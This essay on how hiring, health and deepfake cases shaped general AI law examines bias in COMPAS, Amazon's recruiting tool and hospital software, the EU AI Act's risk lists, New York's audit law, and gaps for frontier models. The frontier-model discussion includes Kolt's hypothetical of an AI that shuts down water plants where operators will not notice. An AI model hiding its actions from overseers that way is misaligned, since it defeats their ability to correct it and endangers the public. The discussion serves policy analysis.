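# How hiring, healthcare and deepfakes shaped general AI regulation, and what that meant for frontier risks

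## What general AI regulation is and how an example enters a law

A general AI law covers artificial intelligence across many sectors. The European Union adopted the best-known one, its AI Act, in 2024, and Colorado passed a narrower law the same year. A sectoral rule covers AI in one field, often through a law older than the technology. In May 2022, for example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. The law professor Margot Kaminski lists some of the agency's examples in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), including a chatbot that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment, a tool that counts keystrokes per minute, and a game-like test that a blind person cannot take. An employer breaks the law if such a tool screens out someone who could do the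 job with reasonable accommodations, whether or not the tool counts as AI.

A general AI law applies to whatever counts as AI, and that category is very wide. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), reports five AI-related bills in US states in 2015 and sixty in 2022. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and almost 150 that they enacted. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call all of it "AI legislation", whether the subject is deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), biased decisions or rogue systems. Claire Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), makes a similar point about the word "AI", which people use both for a statistical program that screens job applications and for a chatbot that simulates emotional intimacy.

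Legislators writing for so broad a category need examples to work from, and most often they have pictured a hiring tool, a health algorithm or a deepfake. Flagship domains are fields like these, which lawmakers and the public repeatedly cite as the standard example of AI harm. Some critics argue that the focus on these domains left no public body in charge of the most capable models and the risk of losing control of them. Others argue that talk of catastrophe has drawn attention away from the harms people already suffer. Both criticisms assume that the examples lawmakers have in mind affect the statute, so it helps to identify which parts of it they could affect.

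### Regulating a use and regulating a model

A legislature can regulate a use of AI, such as ranking job applicants, regardless of the software involved, or it can regulate a model regardless of how people use it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this difference mattered little for years. The builder of a task-specific system starts with one task and a set of past cases with known answers, then trains the system to reproduce those answers, so each system comes with a particular use. A general-purpose model learns by filling in missing pieces of enormous amounts of text or other data. It isn't trained for a particular task, and other companies later adapt it to jobs its builder may never have thought of.

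Wang and colleagues mostly favor regulating uses of AI. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone decide about a person, so they raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of rules can sensibly cover them. A general-purpose model, however, may write both children's stories and legal drafts. Its applications share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and rules based on those features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They miss a small model that spreads misinformation but cover a harmless climate simulation. They also encourage evasion. When the EU wrote its rules on genetically modified crops around one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, seed producers switched to inducing mutations with chemicals and radiation, with risks that may be as large or larger.

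Yet Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers when rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They add that penalties after the fact may be inadequate for irreversible damage. Loss of control looks like a strong candidate for this exception, since a model could escape its developer's control before anyone has sold it for any use. The main remaining dispute is whether the risk is plausible enough.

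### Eight choices, filled in twice

Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide what it regulates, what triggers it, who carries the duties, when the duties apply, which harm it names, what evidence companies must produce, what remedy follows a failure, and who enforces it. A drafter with a hiring tool in mind will find an obvious answer to each of these questions.

The answers change for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because that standard changes as the field advances, statutes usually use a compute threshold instead, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developers' or users' control and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In a hypothetical case from Kolt that comes close to this, engineers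 ask a system to save energy at water treatment plants, and it learns to switch plants off in situations that its operators will not notice.

The table compares typical answers for the two cases. The right-hand column assumes internal deployment, meaning the model is used inside the company that built it.

| Choice | Software that ranks job applicants | Frontier model before release |
|---|---|---|
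| Thing regulated | The tool as an employer uses it | The model, and how the company trains, tests and secures it |
| Trigger | A hiring purpose, or a decision that materially affects access to work | Training compute, or a dangerous capability that tests reveal |
| Duty-holder | The vendor (developer) and the employer (deployer) | The developer, often the only company involved |
| Moment | Before sale or first use, then at intervals | During training and internal deployment |
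| Harm named | Discrimination, or the unfair rejection of one person | Loss of control, and damage to people who never used the model |
| Evidence | Accuracy on past cases, selection rates by group | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, logs of what the model did |
| Remedy | Notice, human review, damages, withdrawal of the tool | Limits on access, repair of safeguards, a halt to training or use |
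| Enforcer | An equality or consumer agency, an attorney general, the courts | A body whose staff can examine models and order a halt |

Some rows matter more than others. If a law applies only to hiring, or only once a product goes on sale, its provisions on evidence and remedies don't cover an unreleased model, however good they are. Kolt found this problem in the draft AI Act, which excluded systems developed for scientific research and development from every requirement. The exclusion matters little for hiring software, which ranks nobody until an employer installs it. With a frontier model, however, the danger may arise during development. Kolt saw the same focus on deployment outside legislation: several leading companies had agreed on good practice for deploying language models, with no publicly known equivalent for research, and a database recorded safety incidents in deployed systems,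 while none covered incidents in the laboratory.

Choosing who bears a legal duty also involves assumptions about how AI is developed and used. Wang and colleagues observe that the developer of a task-specific tool often works closely with the customer, so both can foresee what might go wrong, and foreseeability is a basic condition of legal liability in most settings. Asking the vendor what the tool is for makes sense in that case. In the version of the AI Act that Kolt examined, the same approach was lenient on general-purpose developers, because a provider could escape the high-risk requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. And when a developer has not released a model, duties that fall on customers apply to nobody.

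The hiring example also gives a misleading picture of the evidence that testing can provide, though this is less obvious. To test a ranking tool, an evaluator holds back some past cases, runs the tool on them and compares its output with the known outcomes. A second evaluator can repeat the test. Showing that the tool is fair is still difficult; Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. But the evaluator knows what task the tool is meant to do. With a general-purpose model, Wang and colleagues explain, evaluators fall back on broad capabilities such as reasoning, which often have only a tenuous link to performance in real work, and later fine-tuning or a different prompt can change the model's behavior. They cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, as an example of using the wrong template. Its definition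 of AI includes systems that generate content, yet it would require companies to disclose the owners of their datasets and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A company could provide this information for a résumé classifier but could hardly do so for a general-purpose model.

The last row, on the enforcer, needs a stricter standard than whether some agency has an interest in the subject. A risk has an institutional home when one public body passes four tests:

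1. Its mandate names the risk.
2. It has the power to obtain the information it needs.
3. Its staff can assess that information.
4. It can order a change or a halt.

For the risk of a reactor accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission meets all four criteria. The EEOC falls short on hiring discrimination because it has to sue to make a private employer stop using a tool. A flagship domain such as hiring can therefore have plenty of law and still lack an agency that meets all four criteria, so it may be too simple to treat hiring as well governed and frontier models as neglected.

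### Why vivid cases drive lawmaking

Political scientists and lawyers were studying how examples get onto the agenda long before AI was an issue. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an instance of it. People who know little about a danger take the apparent beliefs of others as information, and some who have private doubts repeat the common view to win approval or avoid censure. Each repetition makes the instance easier to recall, which makes the belief more plausible to the next person. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade, and the activists who try to start one availability entrepreneurs. Environmental groups used Love Canal, a toxic waste site in New York State, in this way, and corporations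 that wanted to limit lawsuits used strikingly large damage awards.

This theory can easily be misused to dismiss whatever the public worries about. Kuran and Sunstein say that following others can be rational for a person with little information, and that such campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to a long-neglected problem. They count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. Showing that a cascade led legislators to regulate biased hiring software would therefore not settle whether they were right to act. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) goes further and disputes Sunstein's account of public fear. It argues that people's perceptions of risk reflect their cultural worldviews, and that expert cost-benefit analysis overlooks a real conflict about values. If so, a case of racial or sexual bias moves legislators because of what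 equality means to them and their voters, and better statistics on rare disasters would do little to change their priorities.

Other research starts from events. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or symbol that pushes a problem up the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland made the idea more precise by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a definable area or community, and reaches policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Such an event works by exposing a failure of existing policy, which gives people who already have a solution a short time to push it through. Disasters are only "potential" focusing events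 because nobody can tell beforehand which will have this effect, and many have little. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Birkland concludes that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized.

Biased hiring software fits this definition poorly because no single disaster brought it to notice. It fits better with research summarized by DeLeo and colleagues, which finds that accumulated experience, rather than one-off events, tends to make new policy possible. The theory also suggests, uncomfortably, that a frontier model incident inside a company, with no visible damage outside, would resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez.

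The image of a technology can change without a disaster, and that change can move the issue to other institutions. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) use nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity too cheap to meter; two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones link an issue's policy image (the common understanding of what it is about) to its policy venue (the committee, agency or court with authority over it). While an issue looks technical, a small circle of specialists controls it. Once somebody redefines it as a question of safety or rights, other institutions claim a say, and newcomers gain influence over the outcome.

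Boine describes two such images of AI without using the term. In one, AI is software that makes or influences decisions about people. The harms are discrimination and opacity, and the relevant laws cover privacy, fundamental rights, product safety and consumer protection. In the other, AI is a capability that grows toward the human level and beyond. It is compared to nuclear weapons, and the remedy is to monitor and test the most capable systems. Boine argues that scandals from 2016 onward led the drafters of the AI Act to see AI in the first way, and that the Act's list of high-risk uses (uses that carry special duties because of their risk) resembles a list of those scandals.

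The striking resemblance is weaker evidence of cause than it seems, because a drafter who ignored the news and worked only from existing law and products might have written much the same list. By Boine's own account, policymakers of that period mostly meant facial recognition, targeted advertising, content curation and automated decisions when they spoke of AI. Wang and colleagues point out that regulators already had sector-specific rules for employment, credit, housing and public benefits.

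In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, blamed the way government worked more than the public mood. He argued that the order in which US agencies took up health risks depended more on publicity, politics and chance than on the size of the danger. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with authority to compare risks across agencies. Kuran and Sunstein likewise wanted to insulate officials from sudden public demands.

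All these accounts explain how a problem gains attention, but they do not establish that it does so at the expense of another. That claim needs separate evidence that attention is scarce enough for time spent on hiring bias to reduce the time spent on frontier models.

### Large, rare harms and the choice of legal tool

Kolt argues that AI law neglects rare, very large harms, which he calls algorithmic black swans. He attributes this partly to psychology. People, including lawmakers, systematically overlook extreme and unlikely events, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to set aside whatever they cannot quantify. Companies will not make up for this neglect, since they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a disaster and face rivals who may be less careful. Kolt also blames the form of the law. The AI Act grew out of product safety law, which protects the individual consumer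 from a defective product. Canada's draft law of the same period defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss. Harm to a political institution, or a small loss spread over millions of people, does not fit naturally into such a definition.

This argument needs two qualifications. Kolt was writing about drafts of the AI Act, and the final version sets duties for general-purpose models above a compute threshold, so the complaint that European law almost entirely exempts such models is out of date. Kolt's black swans also cover much more than loss of control. They include insecure code, chemical weapons (researchers adapted a drug-discovery model that produced designs for 40,000 toxic agents in six hours) and the large-scale manipulation of voters with generated content. Legislators have a similar fear about deepfakes, so some laws that came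 from a flagship domain address a harm on Kolt's list.

Kaminski argues that the problems start with the decision to treat AI harms as risks. Risk regulation, as lawmakers have applied it to AI, means measuring possible harms in advance, reducing them, and accepting the rest for the sake of the benefits. It brings what Kaminski calls policy baggage from fields such as environmental law. Regulators who use it tend to assume that the technology will be used and look for ways to fix it, an approach the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin called "techno-correctionist". Risk regulation handles quantifiable harms better than injuries to dignity or autonomy. It lets experts settle policy questions as though they were technical, and it usually doesn't compensate people who are harmed, so a company may have an impact assessment on file while a rejected applicant gets no money.

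Kaminski also found gaps in the main laws and proposals of the time, including the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation, and federal and Washington State bills. None provided for true licensing, and all made too little use of compulsory kill switches, emergency training and fixed thresholds for shutting a system down. By contrast, American regulators keep medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until someone has shown that they are safe enough. A regulator would want the missing tools if a frontier model slipped out of control, and some of them would also help job applicants. On this view, everyday and frontier harms compete less than the two complaints suggest, because the same light regulation deals badly with both.

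Kolt and Kaminski offer different reasons why a law might not include the power to halt a frontier model, and later laws can help distinguish them. If legislators left out that power because they were thinking about smaller and more familiar harms, then a law written with frontier models in mind should contain it. If the cause is a habit of light risk regulation, even that law will consist mostly of assessments, reports and internal procedures, and the company will still decide whether to stop.

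## 2016 to 2020: hiring tools and health algorithms become the standard cases

The best-known examples of AI harm date from the late 2010s. The first came from criminal justice. In 2016 journalists examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. News of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool followed in 2018, and a study of racial bias in hospital software in 2019. In each case a program scored or ranked people to help someone choose among them, and one group fared worse than another. Lawmakers in Illinois, Washington, New York and Brussels were soon writing rules with such programs in mind.

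### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, based partly on answers to a questionnaire. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters tested it. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records to look for a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

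| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows made the news. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe's reply relied on the third row, which ProPublica had also published. A judge who sees a higher-risk score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for black and white defendants with such scores.

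Both sides had their numbers right. The two standards conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its higher-risk scores that prove correct, and *t* the share of its reoffenders who had such a score. The share of harmless people with a higher-risk score is then

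*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

In the Broward data, *p* was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If *v* had been 61 percent and *t* 62 percent for both groups, roughly the figures for all defendants together, the formula would still give error rates of 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in reoffending rates, and Northpointe could have closed it only by letting the same score mean different things for different races, or by building a far more accurate tool.

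This arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. The data record arrests and bookings, so if the police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the difference in *p* is partly a difference in policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that the reporters had made a mistake in building their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorts the third row of the table but has little effect on the first two, so the finding that drew the most attention still holds.

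ProPublica cites an earlier study that had found a similar gap in a different scoring tool. In that 2006 study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that the tool had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white people. The study covered 532 men on a work-release program and set off no comparable debate. Eric Holder, when he was US attorney general, had also asked the federal sentencing commission to look into bias. Officials therefore knew of the problem before 2016, and ProPublica's investigation mainly gave it a name and two memorable numbers.

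### Amazon's recruiting tool and a health algorithm

The Amazon case became just as famous on much thinner evidence. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. Since 2014, a team at Amazon had been building programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. It trained them on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and favored masculine language. Engineers made it treat those terms as neutral but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. Amazon had dropped it by early 2017.

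Nobody outside Amazon has seen selection rates for the tool, and no rejected applicant has come forward. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Bias may not have been the decisive defect, since Arab News' version of the story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), adds that the technology was returning results almost at random. The case is still a fair warning that a program that learns from past hiring will learn past preferences, and that deleting the obvious words may not prevent this. Amazon found the fault in a system it had built for itself, and the public learned of it through a leak more than a year after the project ended.

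The health study is the strongest of the three. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals and insurers use to pick patients for programs with extra nursing and easier appointments. It used the records and software scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent were automatically considered for the hospital's program. At that cutoff, black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify.

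The bias arose because the software's developer used predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness when trying to find the patients with the greatest needs. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, about $1,800 a year less in these data, partly because black patients have worse access to care. The software could therefore predict costs equally well for both races and still rank sicker black patients below healthier white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting patients by illness instead would raise the share who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

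Critics and defenders of COMPAS had to choose between two reasonable standards of fairness. The hospital software, by contrast, had an identifiable design error, which a test exposed and a repair mostly fixed. A legislator who took this as the typical case could reasonably expect audits and assessments to solve many problems.

There were other AI stories in this period. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on facial recognition programs that were notably bad at identifying black women. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung) gives particular weight to Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of manipulating voters through targeted political advertising. But the scoring cases suited lawmakers better. Each had a decision, someone who made it, and an affected person whom discrimination law already protected, whereas Cambridge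 Analytica's alleged victim was an electorate. The fit was not quite perfect, because all the bias in these studies is statistical and appears only when someone compares thousands of people, so the figures could not show that any one defendant's or patient's score was wrong.

### The first rules: notices, assessments and audits

An early New York City law set up a task force to survey city agencies' "automated decision systems", which *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) describes as algorithms that make decisions or help people make them. The task force also had to consider how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation of it. The law did not apply directly to private companies.

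Illinois turned to private employers in its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force from January 2020. Some employers were asking applicants to record answers to set questions and using software to analyze the recordings. The act requires them to tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms how the software works and which characteristics it assesses, and get consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted. In its original form the act required no test for bias, did not define artificial intelligence and named no penalty. (The first deepfake laws, in Texas and California, date from the same year, 2019.)

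Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make larger companies and data brokers assess the impact of their "high-risk automated decision systems". These included systems that posed a significant risk of biased or inaccurate decisions affecting consumers, and systems that evaluated people's work performance, health or economic situation in ways that could significantly affect them. A company would have had to describe the system, its data and its purpose, weigh its risks to privacy and fairness, and correct any problems it found. Congress did not pass the bill. Its definitions would mostly not have covered a model that only wrote text unless someone used it to evaluate consumers.

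According to Kaminski, regulators in those years converged on having developers monitor their data, assess a system's impact, reduce its harms and perhaps disclose some information. The scandals explain the emphasis on data and bias, but they don't fully explain why regulators chose impact assessments. Kaminski traces that choice partly to environmental law. In both fields, harm is widespread, its causes are hard to prove in court, and each victim has little reason to sue, so lawmakers might well have chosen the same tool even if the famous cases had been different.

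### New York's bias audit and its record

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, comes closest to a statute based on the Amazon story. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The employer is responsible even when a vendor built the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

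An audit must report impact ratios. Under the rules in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), the ratio for a group is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 650 applicants and passes 171 of them on to a recruiter:

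| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 350 | 105 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 |
| White men | 250 | 80 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.78 |
| White women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.78 |
| Black women | 100 | 16 | 16% | 0.50 |

Only the combined categories show that the ratio for black women is 0.50, compared with 0.73 for women as a whole. Since 1978 federal agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite them in a lawsuit under older discrimination law.

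When a tool gives scores and leaves the cutoff to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of those are men, women have a quarter of men's chance of an interview. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that picked people at random would pass easily. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the impact ratio, the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino run an auditing firm and have an interest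 in more thorough audits, but the example above doesn't depend on their findings.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, so a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided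 that the law did not apply to them.

The city's own enforcement did little to resolve this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The auditors criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), they found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where DCWP had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, though these are the employers an enforcer needs to find. DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits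 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

New York had a statute dedicated to hiring bias and an agency assigned to enforce it, DCWP, but the agency was not equipped for the job. It could not reliably find out who was using the hiring tools, let alone judge the tools. Anyone who argues that everyday harms took resources away from frontier risks has to account for how little went to hiring bias, one of the most prominent of those harms.

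### Longer-term risks in the EU's ethics guidelines

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, began with voluntary ethics guidelines. In June 2018 it convened a High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG) of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society, which published *Draft Ethics Guidelines* for comment that December. The draft discusses many decisions about individuals, such as a system misreading a claim for medicine and wrongly refusing to pay. Its list of "critical concerns" covers identifying people without consent, AI systems that pass for humans, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns", but not hiring.

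The draft warns that the last of these had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it. It then argues that some scenarios look very unlikely today but could do very great harm, so a risk-assessment approach should keep them in view and put resources into reducing the uncertainty. Its examples are artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explains that self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". The draft thus presented EU policymakers with a risk close to loss of control more than two years before the Commission proposed a law.

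The final version of April 2019 keeps a short passage on longer-term concerns, which still mentions "black swans" and unknown unknowns and calls for regular assessment of the subject. The main text no longer includes the three examples, the explanation of how a system could lose alignment, or the request for resources. According to a single footnote, some people see AGI, superintelligence and similar possibilities as long-term concerns, but many others consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines* that the section "disappeared completely". This is wrong, though they quote the footnote and are right that little else of substance remained.

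Accounts of why this happened differ. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed several members, report that two scholars in the group threatened to leave if the concerns stayed in. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, neither confirms nor denies this. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), she recalls that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting. Most agreed that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether these two were real examples. Members often did not divide along industry, academic and civil society lines, and the more than 500 public comments were just as divided. Since the group worked by consensus, a determined minority could block strong wording on either side.

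The edit therefore shows that European experts had considered the risk by 2018 and that many found it implausible, but not that attention to biased hiring tools or health software displaced it. No account of the drafting describes such a trade-off, and the same revision also weakened the guidelines on nearer problems. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had worked with a colleague on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out, including citizen scoring and automated facial identification. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members got the term removed. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger's complaint that the final text had lost its substance on long-term risks, but also on "concrete applications, and case studies". Because the guidelines were voluntary, even the December wording would not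 have required companies to do anything.

### The White Paper's test and the exception for recruitment

In June 2019 the same expert group recommended legal duties for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, about to become president of the Commission, promised legislation. The Commission set out its plan in the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020, which separated high-risk applications from all others and proposed new requirements only for the high-risk ones.

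To count as high-risk, an application had to be in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be likely to cause significant risk. Diagnostic software in a hospital could meet both conditions. The White Paper gave a hospital's appointment system as a counterexample, because it is in a risky sector but its failure would not normally endanger anyone.

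Recruitment does not fit this scheme, because employers in every sector hire people, and most of them are outside the risky sectors. So the Commission made an exception. AI used in recruitment, or in ways that affect workers' rights, would always count as high-risk, and so would remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. The Commission justified the exception for recruitment by citing the importance of such decisions to individuals and the EU's existing law on equality at work. The exception is stronger evidence of a flagship domain's influence than a mere mention would be, because the drafters set aside their general test to include hiring. But the reference to equality law also supports the rival explanation, that they were extending rules they already had.

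In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, ethicists called the division into high-risk and low-risk sectors too coarse. They feared that anything not clearly flagged as high-risk could enter the European market and later do harm in unexpected fields. Smuha and Yeung add that the Commission ignored the expert group's advice to take a precautionary approach to unacceptable harm. It instead proposed checking high-risk systems before sale, much as the EU does with toys, radio equipment and medical devices.

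A general-purpose model fails the first part of the White Paper's test because it belongs to no sector. The rules would have covered it only once somebody built it into a hospital system or a recruiting tool, and then only for that use. It is hard to call this neglect, because the White Paper came out in February 2020, a few months before OpenAI's GPT-3, the first model to show a wide public how many tasks one system could perform. The Commission no longer had that excuse in April 2021, when it replaced the two-part test with a list of high-risk uses.

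## From 2021: general laws built on lists of high-risk uses

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on April 21, 2021. Canada's government introduced its own bill in June 2022, and South Korea's National Assembly passed a law in December 2024. All three governments wanted to cover AI in every sector while leaving most of it alone, and they tried to do this by singling out certain uses for special duties. The EU and South Korea also adopted rules for general-purpose or very large systems, and Canada's government proposed some before its bill died. The three cases are therefore a rough test of whether building a law on a list of uses prevents it from including such rules.

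### The risk tiers and the two routes to high risk

Article 5 of the draft *AI Act* bans four practices: harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques, harmful manipulation that exploits a group's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Police may still use live identification to look for missing children, prevent an attack or find suspects in serious crimes. A much lighter tier requires only that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or when software is reading their emotions, and that anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake disclose that it is artificial. For the rest, the Commission relied on voluntary codes of conduct.

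Most of the text covers high-risk uses, which fall between the bans and the transparency requirements. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and confirm before sale that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider could do that last check itself. National authorities would supervise the providers, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* estimated that this would take 1 to 25 full-time staff per country.

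A system can become high-risk by two routes. The first runs through product law. It applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under EU safety legislation on goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and if that legislation already requires an outside body to check the product. Diagnostic software in a hospital often qualifies this way. The second route is Annex III, a list of 21 entries in eight areas. The Commission official Gross (2021), in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave member states examples from both sides of the line:

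| Area in Annex III | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Searching video footage for a suspect | Unlocking a phone with a face |
| Critical infrastructure | Managing the traffic of self-driving cars | Managing maritime traffic |
| Education | Screening applications for admission | A chatbot on a school's website |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, assigning tasks to Uber drivers | Spell-checking job advertisements |
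| Essential services | Scoring a person's credit at a large bank | Scoring a company's credit |
| Law enforcement | Predicting reoffending to inform a sentence | (no example) |
| Migration and borders | Sorting visa applications by priority | Assigning them to case handlers |
| Courts | Recommending the outcome of a case | Removing names from judgments |

Eleven of the 21 entries concern police or border authorities, and only two concern work. COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting tool each closely match an entry. Healthcare hardly appears, apart from the dispatch of ambulances and other emergency services, because the Commission left medical technology to the product route. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues tested, the most thoroughly documented of the three famous cases, fits neither route well. It chose patients for extra nursing, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether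 it was a medical device. The entry on public benefits would apply only if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, used the software.

The entry on recruitment, by contrast, barely changed in three years of negotiation. In 2021 it covered advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications, and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests. The final version in *AI Act Documents* covers placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

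### How the Commission chose the entries

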